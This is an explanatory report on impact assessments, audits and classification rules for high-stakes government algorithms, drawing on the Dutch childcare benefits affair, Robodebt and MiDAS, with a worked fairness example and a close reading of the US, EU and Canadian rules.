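# Impact Assessments, Audits and Accountable Algorithms for High-Stakes Government AI

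## Background: automated decisions in government and the checks on them

Governments use software to help decide who receives a benefit, which claims to investigate and who may enter a country. Some programs apply fixed rules to a database, while others use machine learning to find patterns in past cases and score each new case based on them. Either kind is high-stakes when its output strongly affects a person's income, liberty or legal status. The person usually cannot go to another agency, because only one pays the benefit or issues the visa.

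*The Inscrutable Code* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards, 2025), a legal study of automated government in the United Kingdom, distinguishes six arrangements by the software's share in the decision. They range from programs that summarise information and set out options for an official to programs that reach a decision and carry it out with nobody involved. In between are programs that recommend a single outcome, act unless an official overrides them, hand the case to a human, or replace a decision that a human has already made. Even a program that only picks cases for an official to examine can do great harm if the agency stops paying people as soon as their cases are picked.

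### Three failures

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority paid parents an allowance in advance, based on an estimate of the year's costs. From 2013 it used a self-learning "risk classification model" to choose which applications to check. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The authority suspended payments to families whose applications were selected, and the official who reviewed the file could not see what had produced the score. The rule that officials applied next did the most damage. Under their "all or nothing" reading of the law, described in the Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021), a parent who could not document part of the costs had to repay the whole year's allowance, sometimes about €30,000, and for several years back.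 Between 2012 and 2019 the authority also labelled 25,000 to 35,000 people as malicious or grossly negligent, without adequate grounds in 94% of cases.

Nobody has a firm count of the victims. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026), the finance ministry's progress report on compensation, lists 43,753 recognised victims among the 69,577 parents who had applied by the end of 2025. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the compensated parents were not victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). Officials had assumed that the authority's records of warning letters were incomplete, but government auditors later found them accurate. The ministry said it could not establish the number without reassessing every file.

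Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from about July 2015 to November 2019, calculated welfare debts without machine learning. It spread a person's income from tax records evenly over a period and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and then claimed benefits while out of work would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 fortnights for which they had truthfully reported no income. The scheme treated anyone who failed to explain the discrepancy as owing a debt. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Justice Beach (2026) found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into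 the Robodebt Scheme* gives a higher count of victims, at more than 500,000. Beach approved a settlement of A$475 million in compensation, in addition to about A$112 million from an earlier settlement.

In October 2013, the US state of Michigan began running its unemployment insurance on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. When an employer's figures did not match a claimant's, MiDAS sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer checked, and treated a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. The state then demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and seized wages and tax refunds to collect it. For almost two years, the system could issue fraud findings with no human involved. When the state later re-examined about 22,000 of these fully automated findings, it withdrew 93% of them. Roughly 40,000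 people were falsely accused of fraud.

The three systems used very different technology, from simple division to a model that revised itself, but their procedures were similar. In each country, a discrepancy or a score put the burden of proof on the claimant, and an unanswered letter or a missing receipt was enough to create a debt.

### Why courts, parliaments and appeals struggled

An appeal works only if the person knows what to contest. Dutch parents who asked the tax authority which information was wrong often got no answer. They could complain only through a telephone call centre. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, found signs of internal instructions from 2013 onward not to help the affected parents. Some parents still won in the lower courts, but the tax authority appealed, and the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing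 reading of the law until 23 October 2019.

In Australia, the tribunal that heard social security appeals rejected income averaging in numerous decisions, and the government had legal advice that the method was unlawful. As Beach recounts, the government kept the scheme going anyway. Each ruling settled only one person's debt and did not force the department to look at the other 400,000.

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022) argue in *A relationship and not a thing* that, at least in American law, there is a structural mismatch between machine-learning errors and lawsuits. The errors come from data about whole groups, but courts hear individuals about their own injuries. The paper's example is Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested with the help of facial recognition. Williams could sue over the arrest, but he would have had no claim just for belonging to a group whose faces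 the software often confuses, and no one could have used an ordinary lawsuit to demand that the police discard the biased training data.

Parliaments have a different difficulty, which is that they never see the rule. A bill goes through committees and debates, whereas a program that puts the same policy into effect goes through procurement. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards count at least 55 automated systems that the British government has used, and for at least 29 of them the public does not know who built the software. Even a parliament that asks may wait a long time. In 2017 the Dutch tax authority's chief legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, wrote an internal memo about serious problems in the childcare system. The Dutch parliament received a version without its most important passages in October 2020, and the full text two months later. (Palmen has since become the state secretary in charge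 of compensating the parents.)

The older checks still have value. In the *Bridges* case of 2020, the English Court of Appeal examined the technical evidence on a police force's facial recognition and ruled its use unlawful. The Council of Europe's *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021) called the Dutch failings serious and systemic but judged that the rule of law mechanisms did eventually work. They did so six years after the risk model went into use. The newer checks are meant to find faults sooner, and for everyone affected.

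### Three families of checks

An impact assessment is a structured document that an agency completes before it uses a system, and updates later, stating the system's purpose, data, likely effects and safeguards. The best-known early proposal for governments came from the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, took as one of their models the environmental impact statement, which US federal agencies must write before a project that could significantly affect the environment. Their scheme has five elements:

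- The agency assesses its own existing and planned systems for unfairness and other harm.
- It gives outside researchers a way to examine each system over time.
- It tells the public about a system before acquiring it.
- It invites comments and answers them.
- People whom a system harms, or who find the assessment inadequate, get a procedure for challenging it.

The assessment comes before an agency signs a contract because the agency can still refuse or ask for changes at that point. Reisman and colleagues also wanted to cover software that never goes through procurement, such as the data-analysis platform that Palantir gave the New Orleans police for free and that the city council knew little about. They acknowledged that environmental impact statements, the precedent for their proposal, had not solved environmental degradation, though agencies had become more alert to it. Metcalf and colleagues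 point out that environmental assessment has force because members of the public can go to court over an inadequate one. This is the easiest part of the precedent to leave out, but without it an agency can file a form and not be accountable to anyone in particular.

In an algorithm audit, someone who did not build a system examines it and its results against stated criteria. The idea has roots in accounting and in social science, where researchers had long sent pairs of applicants who differed only in race to the same landlord or employer and compared the replies. Christian Sandvig and colleagues extended that method to online platforms in *Auditing Algorithms* (2014). Two years later, the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. It found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the score had rated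 Black people as higher risk almost twice as often as white people. The company behind COMPAS replied with a different measure, on which the results for the two groups were about equal. The worked example below shows why both calculations were sound.

The third family starts from the design of the software. In "Accountable Algorithms" (2017), Joshua Kroll, Joanna Huey and colleagues argued that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding an agency to account. Publication can help people evade a legitimate check, and it does not prove that the agency ran the published code. They proposed systems that use cryptography to let outsiders verify which rule produced a decision, even if the rule or the data stays secret. Below, "accountable algorithm" refers only to systems of this kind. Metcalf and colleagues are wary of the phrase because they see accountability as a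 relation between people in which one side can make demands on the other, so a program cannot have it.

Robodebt partly supports them. As far as anyone knows, the scheme applied its averaging rule faithfully, so a proof that it had done so would not have revealed the flaw, which was in the rule itself. An impact assessment should have exposed that flaw, but the government already had legal advice pointing it out. Another document would have helped only if someone had both the power and the will to stop the scheme.

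Critics often object that assessments and audits examine a system at only one moment. They want continuous monitoring, which automatically measures a system's results as it makes decisions and raises an alarm when they cross a set limit. Of the failures above, the Dutch case supports this criticism better than Robodebt does. Robodebt was wrong from its first day, so one competent review would have been enough to find the flaw. The Dutch model changed as it learned from new cases, so a clean result in 2013 would have been weak evidence that it was still sound in 2018.

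Governments have written parts of these proposals into binding rules. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, requires federal departments to score planned systems with a questionnaire. In the United States, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025 to replace M-24-10 from 2024. The new memorandum requires safeguards for "high-impact AI", defined as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights, safety or access to services. The European Union's 2024 AI Act, which takes effect in stages, requires public bodies to assess how certain high-risk systems affect fundamental rights.

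### A worked example: 10,000 claims a month

All of these rules concern, in some form, whether a system treats groups fairly, which can be measured in several ways. Suppose an agency pays a benefit and each month runs software on 10,000 claims, one per person, to flag possible overpayments for investigation. The claimants fall into two groups. Later sections also use this invented example.

| | Group A | Group B |
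|---|---|---|
| Claims | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Truly overpaid | 320 | 80 |
| Flagged | 400 | 200 |
| Flagged correctly | 160 | 40 |
| Flagged wrongly | 240 | 160 |
| **Selection rate** | 5% | 10% |
| **False positive rate** | 3.1% | 8.3% |
| **Precision** | 40% | 20% |
| **Detection rate** | 50% | 50% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that the system flags, which is 5% in Group A (400 of 8,000 claims) and 10% in Group B (200 of 2,000). The false positive rate is the share flagged among people who did nothing wrong, here those whose payments are correct. It is about 3.1% in Group A (240 of 7,680) and 8.3% in Group B (160 of 1,920). Precision is the share of flagged people whose payments are in fact incorrect, which is 40% in Group A (160 of 400) and 20% in Group B (40 of 200).

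Group B does worse on all three measures. Its members are twice as likely to be investigated, and investigations of them are half as likely to find anything. But the detection rate, the share of true overpayments that the system catches, is 50% for both groups (160 of 320 and 40 of 80). An agency that reported only the detection rate could call its system even-handed without stating anything false.

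Real disparities can be larger. Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, has published odds ratios for the Dutch childcare checks, which compare the odds of selection for people of foreign descent with the odds for others. The ratio for the risk classification model was 8.39 in 2014 and 5.74 in 2018, compared with about 2.1 in the invented agency. These ratios do not show how many of the selected applications contained errors. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, condemned the use of nationality on a different ground, finding that the distinction had no objective justification. Its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) fined the finance minister €2.75 million for this and two other unlawful uses of nationality data.

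In the example, 4% of claims are overpaid in both groups. Nothing in the arithmetic therefore forces the gaps, and a better system could bring all four measures level. That changes once the underlying rates differ. Write *p* for the share of a group's claims that are overpaid, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false positive rate. Then

precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If two groups have the same *d* and *f* but a different *p*, their precision must differ. Suppose that 8% of Group B's claims were overpaid, 160 in all, and that the agency had repaired its system so that both groups had a detection rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 3.1%. It would flag 80 of Group B's claims correctly and about 58 wrongly. Precision would be 58% in Group B and still 40% in Group A, and the selection rates would be 6.9% in Group B and 5% in Group A. The agency could instead equalize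 precision at 40% by flagging 200 of Group B's claims, 80 of them correctly. But then 6.5% of the people in Group B with correct payments (120 of 1,840) would be investigated, more than twice the rate in Group A.

Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, proved general versions of this result after the dispute over COMPAS, where recorded reoffending differed between the groups. When the underlying rates differ, no system can equalize all of these measures across groups, except in special cases such as perfect prediction. Choosing which inequality to accept is therefore a policy decision. Someone wrongly investigated will care most about the false positive rate, while a manager with too few investigators will care most about precision.

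The agency also lacks some of the figures in the table. It can calculate selection rates from its logs, if it records who belongs to which group, and precision from its finished investigations. But it learns only of the 200 overpayments it catches each month, not the 200 it misses, so it cannot calculate the detection rate unless it also checks a random sample of the claims the system did not flag. The missed overpayments distort the false positive rate less because overpayments are rare. If the agency assumed it had missed none, it would calculate a rate of 3.06% for Group A instead of the true 3.13%.

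## Deciding which systems must be assessed

If a system is not classified as high-impact or high-risk, the AI rules do not require anyone to assess it, test it before launch or offer human review to the people it affects. In both the United States and the European Union, those who want to use or sell the system are the first to decide how to classify it.

### The American test

The White House budget director, Vought (2025), wrote M-25-21 under the title *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The memorandum classifies AI as high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects. The interests that count include civil rights, privacy, health, safety, and access to jobs, housing and critical government services. Because the wording is "a" principal basis, a decision can have more than one, and a score can still be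 one when an official also reads the case file. AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision.

The memorandum then lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, crime forecasting, risk assessments of foreign nationals and federal hiring. For benefits, the list includes decisions on applications and continued eligibility, penalties, and the detection of fraud. But it covers only AI that "serves as a principal basis" for a decision, and whether a tool does so is usually the point in dispute. An official who thinks that a tool merely assists can therefore conclude that it is not on the list and requires no paperwork.

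If the tool is on the list, an agency official can take it off only by determining in writing that it does not meet the definition. The official sends this determination to the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule it at any time and must show it to the budget office on request. The agency must also publish a summary with its reasons, as far as the law allows. Nobody outside the agency has to approve the determination. The agency can also decide that no impact assessment is needed without review by someone who took no part in developing the system, although an assessment itself would require such a reviewer.

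The memorandum exempts pilots from the safeguards if they are "of limited scale and duration" and the chief AI officer certifies them. It sets no maximum number of people or months. The agency must let people opt out "when possible" and must still apply the safeguards "where practicable".

### Two versions of the claims system

The invented agency's software flags 600 of its 10,000 monthly claims as possible overpayments, but 400 of those 600 claims are correct. If every flag automatically opens an investigation, the score is the only basis for opening it, and the system's classification depends on whether an investigation significantly affects the claimant. It plainly does if the agency stops paying the claimant during the investigation. If an investigator only compares two databases and the claimant never hears about it, the agency can argue that the effect is not significant.

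The agency's description of the software matters too. The presumed list includes fraud detection, but many overpayments are honest mistakes, so the agency could call the same software a payment-accuracy tool. This should not exempt it from assessment, because the list also includes decisions about continued eligibility, and the general definition covers uses that are not on the list. But the software might still escape assessment if nobody challenges the description.

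Suppose instead that the software doesn't open investigations and only shows the score to a caseworker. The agency could truthfully write that the score is one of several things the caseworker considers and that a human makes every decision. Whether the score is a principal basis for those decisions depends on how caseworkers use it. Suppose they open 600 investigations a month, 570 on claims that the software scored as high-risk and 30 on other claims. If they follow the score equally often in both groups, they investigate about 5.1% of Group A and 9.8% of Group B, almost the same as the 5% and 10% under automatic referral. Yet the agency could write the same determination if caseworkers ignored the score completely.

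An agency could fairly say that it bases any demand for money on the evidence in the file, because a caseworker studies the file first. But that does not explain why the caseworker opened this file and left thousands of others closed. The harm to the 400 people whose payments were correct comes from being selected.

### The European list and the Canadian directive

The EU's AI Act starts from a closed list of uses in eight areas, including policing, migration, employment and public benefits. For benefits, it covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate a person's eligibility or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim a payment. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include an example very close to the claims system, in which software flags benefit applications with signs of irregularity or fraud and a human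 then examines each one. The Commission classes the software as high-risk despite the human review, because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal.

A system on the list can still escape through one of four exceptions, which the Commission wants read narrowly:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as filing visa documents into fixed folders or spotting incomplete forms.
- It improves the result of work that a human has finished, for example by pointing out contradictions in a completed decision.
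- It compares completed human decisions with earlier ones to find unusual patterns, and does not change any of them without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work, such as finding the legal provisions that a caseworker will need.

None of these exceptions fits a score. The European Commission treats scoring and ranking as more than a procedural task, and a specific evaluation of a case as more than preparation. The exceptions also do not apply to any system that profiles people by using personal data to evaluate such things as their reliability, behaviour or economic situation. A system that scores the likelihood of overpayment would almost certainly profile people, even if a caseworker only glanced at the score.

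Small differences in function can still determine whether a system is high-risk. A chatbot that tells a caseworker an applicant's age can be exempt, but one that answers legal questions about the applicant's eligibility is high-risk. The supplier, or the agency if it built the system itself, makes the first assessment, supervised by national authorities. The list also has gaps. The Commission does not count tax remission as a benefit, so software that assesses people for it falls outside the benefits category.

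Europe does not yet have a record of classification in practice to compare with the American one. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties for listed uses to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use before then come under the Act only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

Canada's directive has a wider scope. It applies to any federal system that assists or replaces human judgment in making an administrative decision about a client or a related assessment. Both versions of the claims system would be covered. The directive excludes systems in a test environment, but calling a trial on real cases a pilot does not make it a test environment. The wide scope is workable because the directive uses a questionnaire to set how strict the duties are, so a minor tool need not carry the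 same burden as a major one.

### Software that only follows rules

M-25-21 excludes automated systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", but it also states that no system is too simple to count as AI. It therefore covers a two-variable formula if a computer learned the weights from past cases, but not a program with a thousand branches if officials wrote them all.

Robodebt's income averaging was a human-written rule. If a US federal agency had run the same scheme under M-25-21, the memorandum would not have required an impact assessment, testing or human review, though other laws would still have applied. The size of the debts would not have mattered, because the memorandum excludes such rules whatever their effects. The result would probably be the same in the EU, because its definition of an AI system requires the system to infer how to produce its output. The European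 Commission notes that not every automated decision-making system meets this definition. Canada's directive expressly includes rule-based systems.

| | United States | European Union | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score opens an investigation | High-impact if the investigation has a significant effect | High-risk | Covered |
| Caseworker sees the score | Depends on how much the caseworker relies on it | High-risk | Covered |
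| Fixed formula calculates a debt | Not covered | Probably not covered | Covered |

One reason to exclude systems that only follow written rules is that an agency might otherwise have to assess every payroll calculation. Another is that lawyers can read a written rule in a way that they cannot read a trained model. But readable rules did not prevent Robodebt. The exclusion also splits systems that combine written rules with AI, because M-25-21 applies only to the functions that rely on AI. In the Dutch childcare affair, a similar policy would have covered the risk model but not the all-or-nothing repayment rule, which did more damage.

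### Reclassifications in 2026

US agencies had until April 2026 to put the safeguards in place for high-impact systems or stop using them. Some reclassified systems instead. In *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the trade publication FedScoop compared successive versions of the agencies' published lists. It reported that the Department of Energy had moved two Microsoft tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, from high-impact to not high-impact. The department did not respond to a request for comment. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. In a statement, the agency described a general effort to confirm the status of its AI and apply the necessary oversight, but gave no reason for this change.

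Those downgrades may well be correct. An office assistant that drafts emails is seldom a principal basis for a decision, and the original label may have been excessive. It is harder to give Customs and Border Protection the same benefit of the doubt. *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (FedScoop, 2026) reports that in July the agency changed its "Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity" tool from high-impact to "presumed high-impact but determined not". It gave no justification and erased the risk management details it had previously published. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, called this possibly the most troubling entry in the inventory. M-25-21 calls for a public summary of the reasons for such determinations.

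The parent department, Homeland Security, did explain another downgrade. It said that the Consular Consolidated Database is an advanced search function for visa applicants' data and that its outputs are not a principal basis for any decision. Yet immigration officers use it with facial recognition to detect fraud when they screen applications. The explanation may be right, but to check it, an outsider would need to know what an officer does after the software reports a mismatch. The department also once raised a system's classification, changing an airport security agency's screening tool to high-impact.

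Immigration and Customs Enforcement's licence-plate capture and analysis tool had been operational since September 2025, but the July list showed it as a pilot again. The agency gave no reason and removed the entries on safeguards, all of which had previously read "in-progress". M-25-21 exempts pilots for "a proposed AI use case", which seems a poor fit for a tool that had already been in operation for months. Drivers can hardly opt out of it either. The agency may have cut the tool back to a real trial, but it published nothing to show this.

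FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.' It stands out* reports that the Department of Health and Human Services has two high-impact uses out of nearly 450, compared with 59% of uses at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The health department determined that another 13 uses presumed to be high-impact did not meet the definition. One was a Palantir tool that extracts details about parents from notices on children separated from them at the border. The department said the tool did not qualify because it is "narrowly focused on extracting key data points" and is not a principal basis for decisions.

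A change in another of its entries shows how much a tool's description can matter. In 2024, the department listed a tool for reports about the safety of children released from its care. The tool would recommend which reports staff should handle first. The 2025 list has a very similar tool that extracts data and checks whether forms are complete, but the entry doesn't mention priorities. The lower classification makes sense if the department removed the ranking, but if only the description changed, software that nobody has to assess could still delay a child's report. The department did not answer FedScoop's questions, and the published text is consistent with either explanation.

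Quinn Anex-Ries, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, questioned whether such determinations were faithful or opportunistic readings of the definition, and noted that the justifications were only two sentences long. A low count does not prove misclassification, since a department can have hundreds of tools for coding and paperwork. But the health department did not even presume high impact for a planned tool to "do the first cut at scoring" scholarship essays, although the definition covers access to education.

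### The hiring memo and the case for a narrow trigger

In August 2026, the federal personnel office offered the most detailed reading of "principal basis" so far. Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, advises agencies that many hiring tools, including some that summarise or score applicants, are generally not high-impact if used properly. The classification depends on whether the AI's output or an official's independent judgment supplies the justification for the decision. Even with an official's signature, a use is high-impact if officials approve the software's results without examining the underlying record, or if the certifying official cannot trace a score to the applicant's answers and the agency's scoring plan.

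This is stricter than the short determinations that agencies have published. The memo's model determination has a blank for the specific facts of the workflow, and it calls for reassessment if tests or audits show that human review is not working. To keep a screening tool out of the high-impact category, an official is supposed to consider the applicant's whole package and be able to reach the same result from the source documents. Doing this saves much less time than the tool is meant to save. An official who is short of time will be tempted to rely on the summary instead, and the paperwork may look the same either way.

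In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Anex-Ries welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool can strongly influence an outcome and still fall outside the safeguards. The clearest example, in his view, was software that assesses candidates and makes recommendations about them. In the EU, by contrast, a tool that ranks job applicants by evaluating their personal characteristics is high-risk however carefully a recruiter checks its output.

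The personnel office replies that caution has drawbacks too. Starr, the office's chief information officer, argues in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* that agencies had been "overly cautious" in assuming that any AI in hiring was high-impact. Starr points out that an employee who tries something new risks blame, while others in the agency get the benefit. Meanwhile applicants wait, and some take other jobs. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80. A more general argument is that an agency that must assess every spelling checker will have less time to assess the system that stops people's benefits.

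That argument supports leaving out trivial tools, and few critics would disagree. It is weaker for software that scores or recommends people. Starr does not estimate how many of the 87 days come from classifying AI as high-impact, and Kupor's memo includes a reminder to agencies that the label does not prohibit a tool. For software that scores or recommends people, an agency could replace much of the argument over wording with a measurement. It could record an official's view of a sample of cases before showing them the software's output, then count how often the output changed the decision.

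## Scoring a system with Canada's questionnaire

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is an online questionnaire that determines how strict a department's duties will be. It converts the department's answers about its system into points, which place the system in one of four impact levels, each with its own safeguards.

A department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to check that the answers match the system it built. It publishes the final results on the government's open data portal. It must then review and update them on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

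### How points become a level

The version in force in 2026 has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning the steps a department takes to manage the risk. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a guide from the body that sets administrative policy for federal departments, gives the maximum for each area:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
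|---|---|---|
| Project: reasons for automating, public scrutiny, legal authority | 10 | 22 |
| System: capabilities, developer, who is accountable | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm: secrecy, explainability, use of protected characteristics | 9 | 15 |
| Decision: the type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact: effects on people, their duration and reversibility | 20 | 52 |
| Data: personal information, sources, security classification | 16 | 55 |
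| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Data quality, procedural fairness and privacy measures | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** |

The tool deducts 15% from the raw impact score only if the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum impact score, determines the level. A score of up to 25% means level I (little to no impact), 26% to 50% level II (moderate), 51% to 75% level III (high) and 76% or more level IV (very high).

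A system with 91 risk points scores about 54%, which puts it in level III. If the department also has 62 of the 77 mitigation points, just over 80%, the tool takes off 15% of 54 and the score falls to 45.9%, in level II. (The official wording could also mean 15 percentage points, which would give 39%, still in level II.) With 61 mitigation points, the department would get no deduction, so the 62nd point has the same effect as removing about 14 risk points. The same 15% reduction moves any system with a raw score between 51% and 58% from level III to level II.

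The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in its 2023 text, attached these safeguards to the two levels:

| | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review | At least one qualified expert | The same |
| Notice | A plain-language notice that the department uses automation | The notice, plus published documentation about the system |
| Explanation | Reasons to any client whom the department refuses a benefit or service | The same |
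| Human involvement | The system may decide alone | A human must make the final decision |
| Approval to operate | None | The department's deputy head |

Peer review and explanation are thus no stricter at level III. In a guide for peer reviewers, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2025) gives a minimum of one expert for both levels, who may work for the government.

The government amended the directive again in June 2025. A draft from the previous November, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), would have required an assistant deputy minister to approve systems at levels I and II, and extended the notice to level I. It still required a human to make the final decision only at level III and above, which is the most important difference between the levels.

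A department with strong mitigation may therefore no longer be required to have a human make the decision. This isn't easy, because the department must first earn most of the available mitigation points. But the points come from measures such as audit trails, privacy assessments and consultations, and none of these has to address the particular harm that raised the score.

### Scoring the claims system

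The invented agency's software, which flags 600 of 10,000 monthly claims, would need an assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) lists launching an investigation into someone's conduct among the decisions the directive covers.

The questions below come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), which gives no points. The points come from Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a completed form for software that sorts Employment Insurance claims. That form used an older version of the tool, so the points are only a guide to how much each answer counts. The table assumes that the agency combines claim files with tax records.

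| Question | Agency's answer | Points on the older form | What the answer rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the system use personal information? | Yes | 4 | Fact |
| Does that information feed into a decision about the same person? | Yes | 2 | Fact |
| Does the data come from several sources? | Yes | 4 | Fact |
| Does the system connect to other IT systems? | Yes | 4 | Fact |
| What kind of decision is it? | Social assistance | 1 | Fact |
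| Can the agency reverse the effects? | "Reversible" | 1 | Judgement |
| How long do the effects last? | "Brief" | 1 | Judgement |
| How much does the decision affect people's economic interests? | "Little to no impact" | 1 | Judgement |

The four data questions add 14 points, and anyone with a diagram of the system could check the answers. The last three questions are about what happens to people, and the agency has wide discretion in answering them. It wrongly flags 400 people each month. "Little to no impact" is a defensible answer if the agency clears most of them within days and keeps paying them in the meantime. If it instead stops payments as soon as the software flags a claim, the tool will still accept that answer, though it is hard to defend.

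The agency might not know how long its investigations last. Under the official instructions, departments choose the option with the lowest score whenever an answer is unknown. An agency that found its delays lasted months would therefore score higher than one that had never measured them. Some of the newer questions, such as whether the training data contains biases, do offer "unsure" as an answer and require an explanation.

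The form also covers unequal treatment. Before launch, a department must state whether it has assessed the system's performance for clients who differ by characteristics such as gender, age, race and disability, whether it found differences, and whether they are justified. The questions don't specify which measure of performance to use or how large a difference is acceptable. If the invented agency had tested only the detection rate, which is the same in both groups, it could truthfully answer that it had found no difference. If it had also tested the false positive rate, it could answer that the gap was justified and explain why in a text box.

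### Revisions since 2019

The questionnaire has nearly doubled in length. An early version, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*, had around 57 questions. A previous edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 85, and the current one has 106.

In April 2023, the government extended the directive to internal decisions such as hiring, performance management and the security screening of employees. According to the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023), departments also had to publish the assessment and the peer review's findings before launching a system. This gives outsiders a chance to object while the department can still change its plans, but the directive does not set a comment period like the one Reisman and colleagues proposed.

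According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the June 2025 amendments aimed to increase transparency, make senior officials more accountable, and improve testing and monitoring. Departments must now approve an assessment as well as review and update it. The secretariat had also proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected effects and staff overrides of the system, and use these records to correct faults. An impact assessment would then draw on evidence from the system in use, which a form completed before launch cannot include.

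The new questions are more specific than the old ones. The form that Employment and Social Development Canada completed had a yes-or-no question on whether the stakes were very high. In the 2025 version, departments instead rate the effect on people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks. They also answer new questions on whether the algorithm considers protected characteristics and whether other variables could stand in for them, as a postcode can for ethnicity. A Canadian department whose model used citizenship as an input, as the Dutch one did, could have completed the older form without having to mention it.

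The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, notes that the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has changed both the questions and the scoring, and that the secretariat's staff call the assessment a work in progress. During the third review of the directive, the secretariat listed the scoring among the topics for later reviews.

### What completed assessments contain

Published assessments cover only some of the government's automated systems, partly because the directive applies only to systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020. If a department later modifies one of these systems significantly, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* calls for a new assessment. The 2023 text of the directive also excluded several bodies that report to Parliament, including the auditor general and the privacy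 commissioner. When the government compiled its first AI register, it had to draw on access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions as well as the assessments.

The immigration department has published several impact assessments on the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal*, including assessments of systems for study permit extensions, work permits, emergency visas for Ukrainians, and facial recognition in the passport programme. Any of these systems can affect whether someone may stay in Canada or travel.

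Readers can still learn little from a published form. The Employment Insurance form covers a model that predicts whether recalculating a past claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The programme generates about 300,000 recalculations a year. Officers concentrate on those likely to change a benefit, and the programme closes those predicted to leave it unchanged, except for random spot checks and cases where the client asks about the file. The system scored 30 points, which put it in level I, so the form listed no requirement for peer review or notice.

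Questions about data accounted for 18 of those 30 points. The five questions about effects on rights, equality, health, economic interests and the environment added one point each, because the department chose "little to no impact" every time. It explained its answers on rights and equality with a paragraph that discusses reducing the backlog and easing officers' workload but not rights or equality. It used the same paragraph to answer four other questions, including why the effects would be brief and reversible.

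The department did give a relevant answer on economic interests. It wrote that the model is 90% accurate at picking out claims whose benefit would stay the same, and that in the worst case it would miss someone who was due a higher benefit. If the 90% is the model's precision, one in ten of the recalculations it marks as "no change" would change somebody's benefit. If it means that the model finds 90% of the claims that need no change, the form gives no figure for the mistakes that cost people money. Either way, a client whose case the programme has closed may have no reason to ask about the file. The department may have had good evidence that few people would lose much, but it did not publish any on the form.

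A second form, among the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, appears to describe the same project. It has a lower score, 27 points, but a higher level, level II, most likely because the two forms used different versions of the tool with different maximum scores. For the claimants, the difference in level could have decided whether an expert reviewed the system. Anyone comparing the points on two forms must first check which version each department used.

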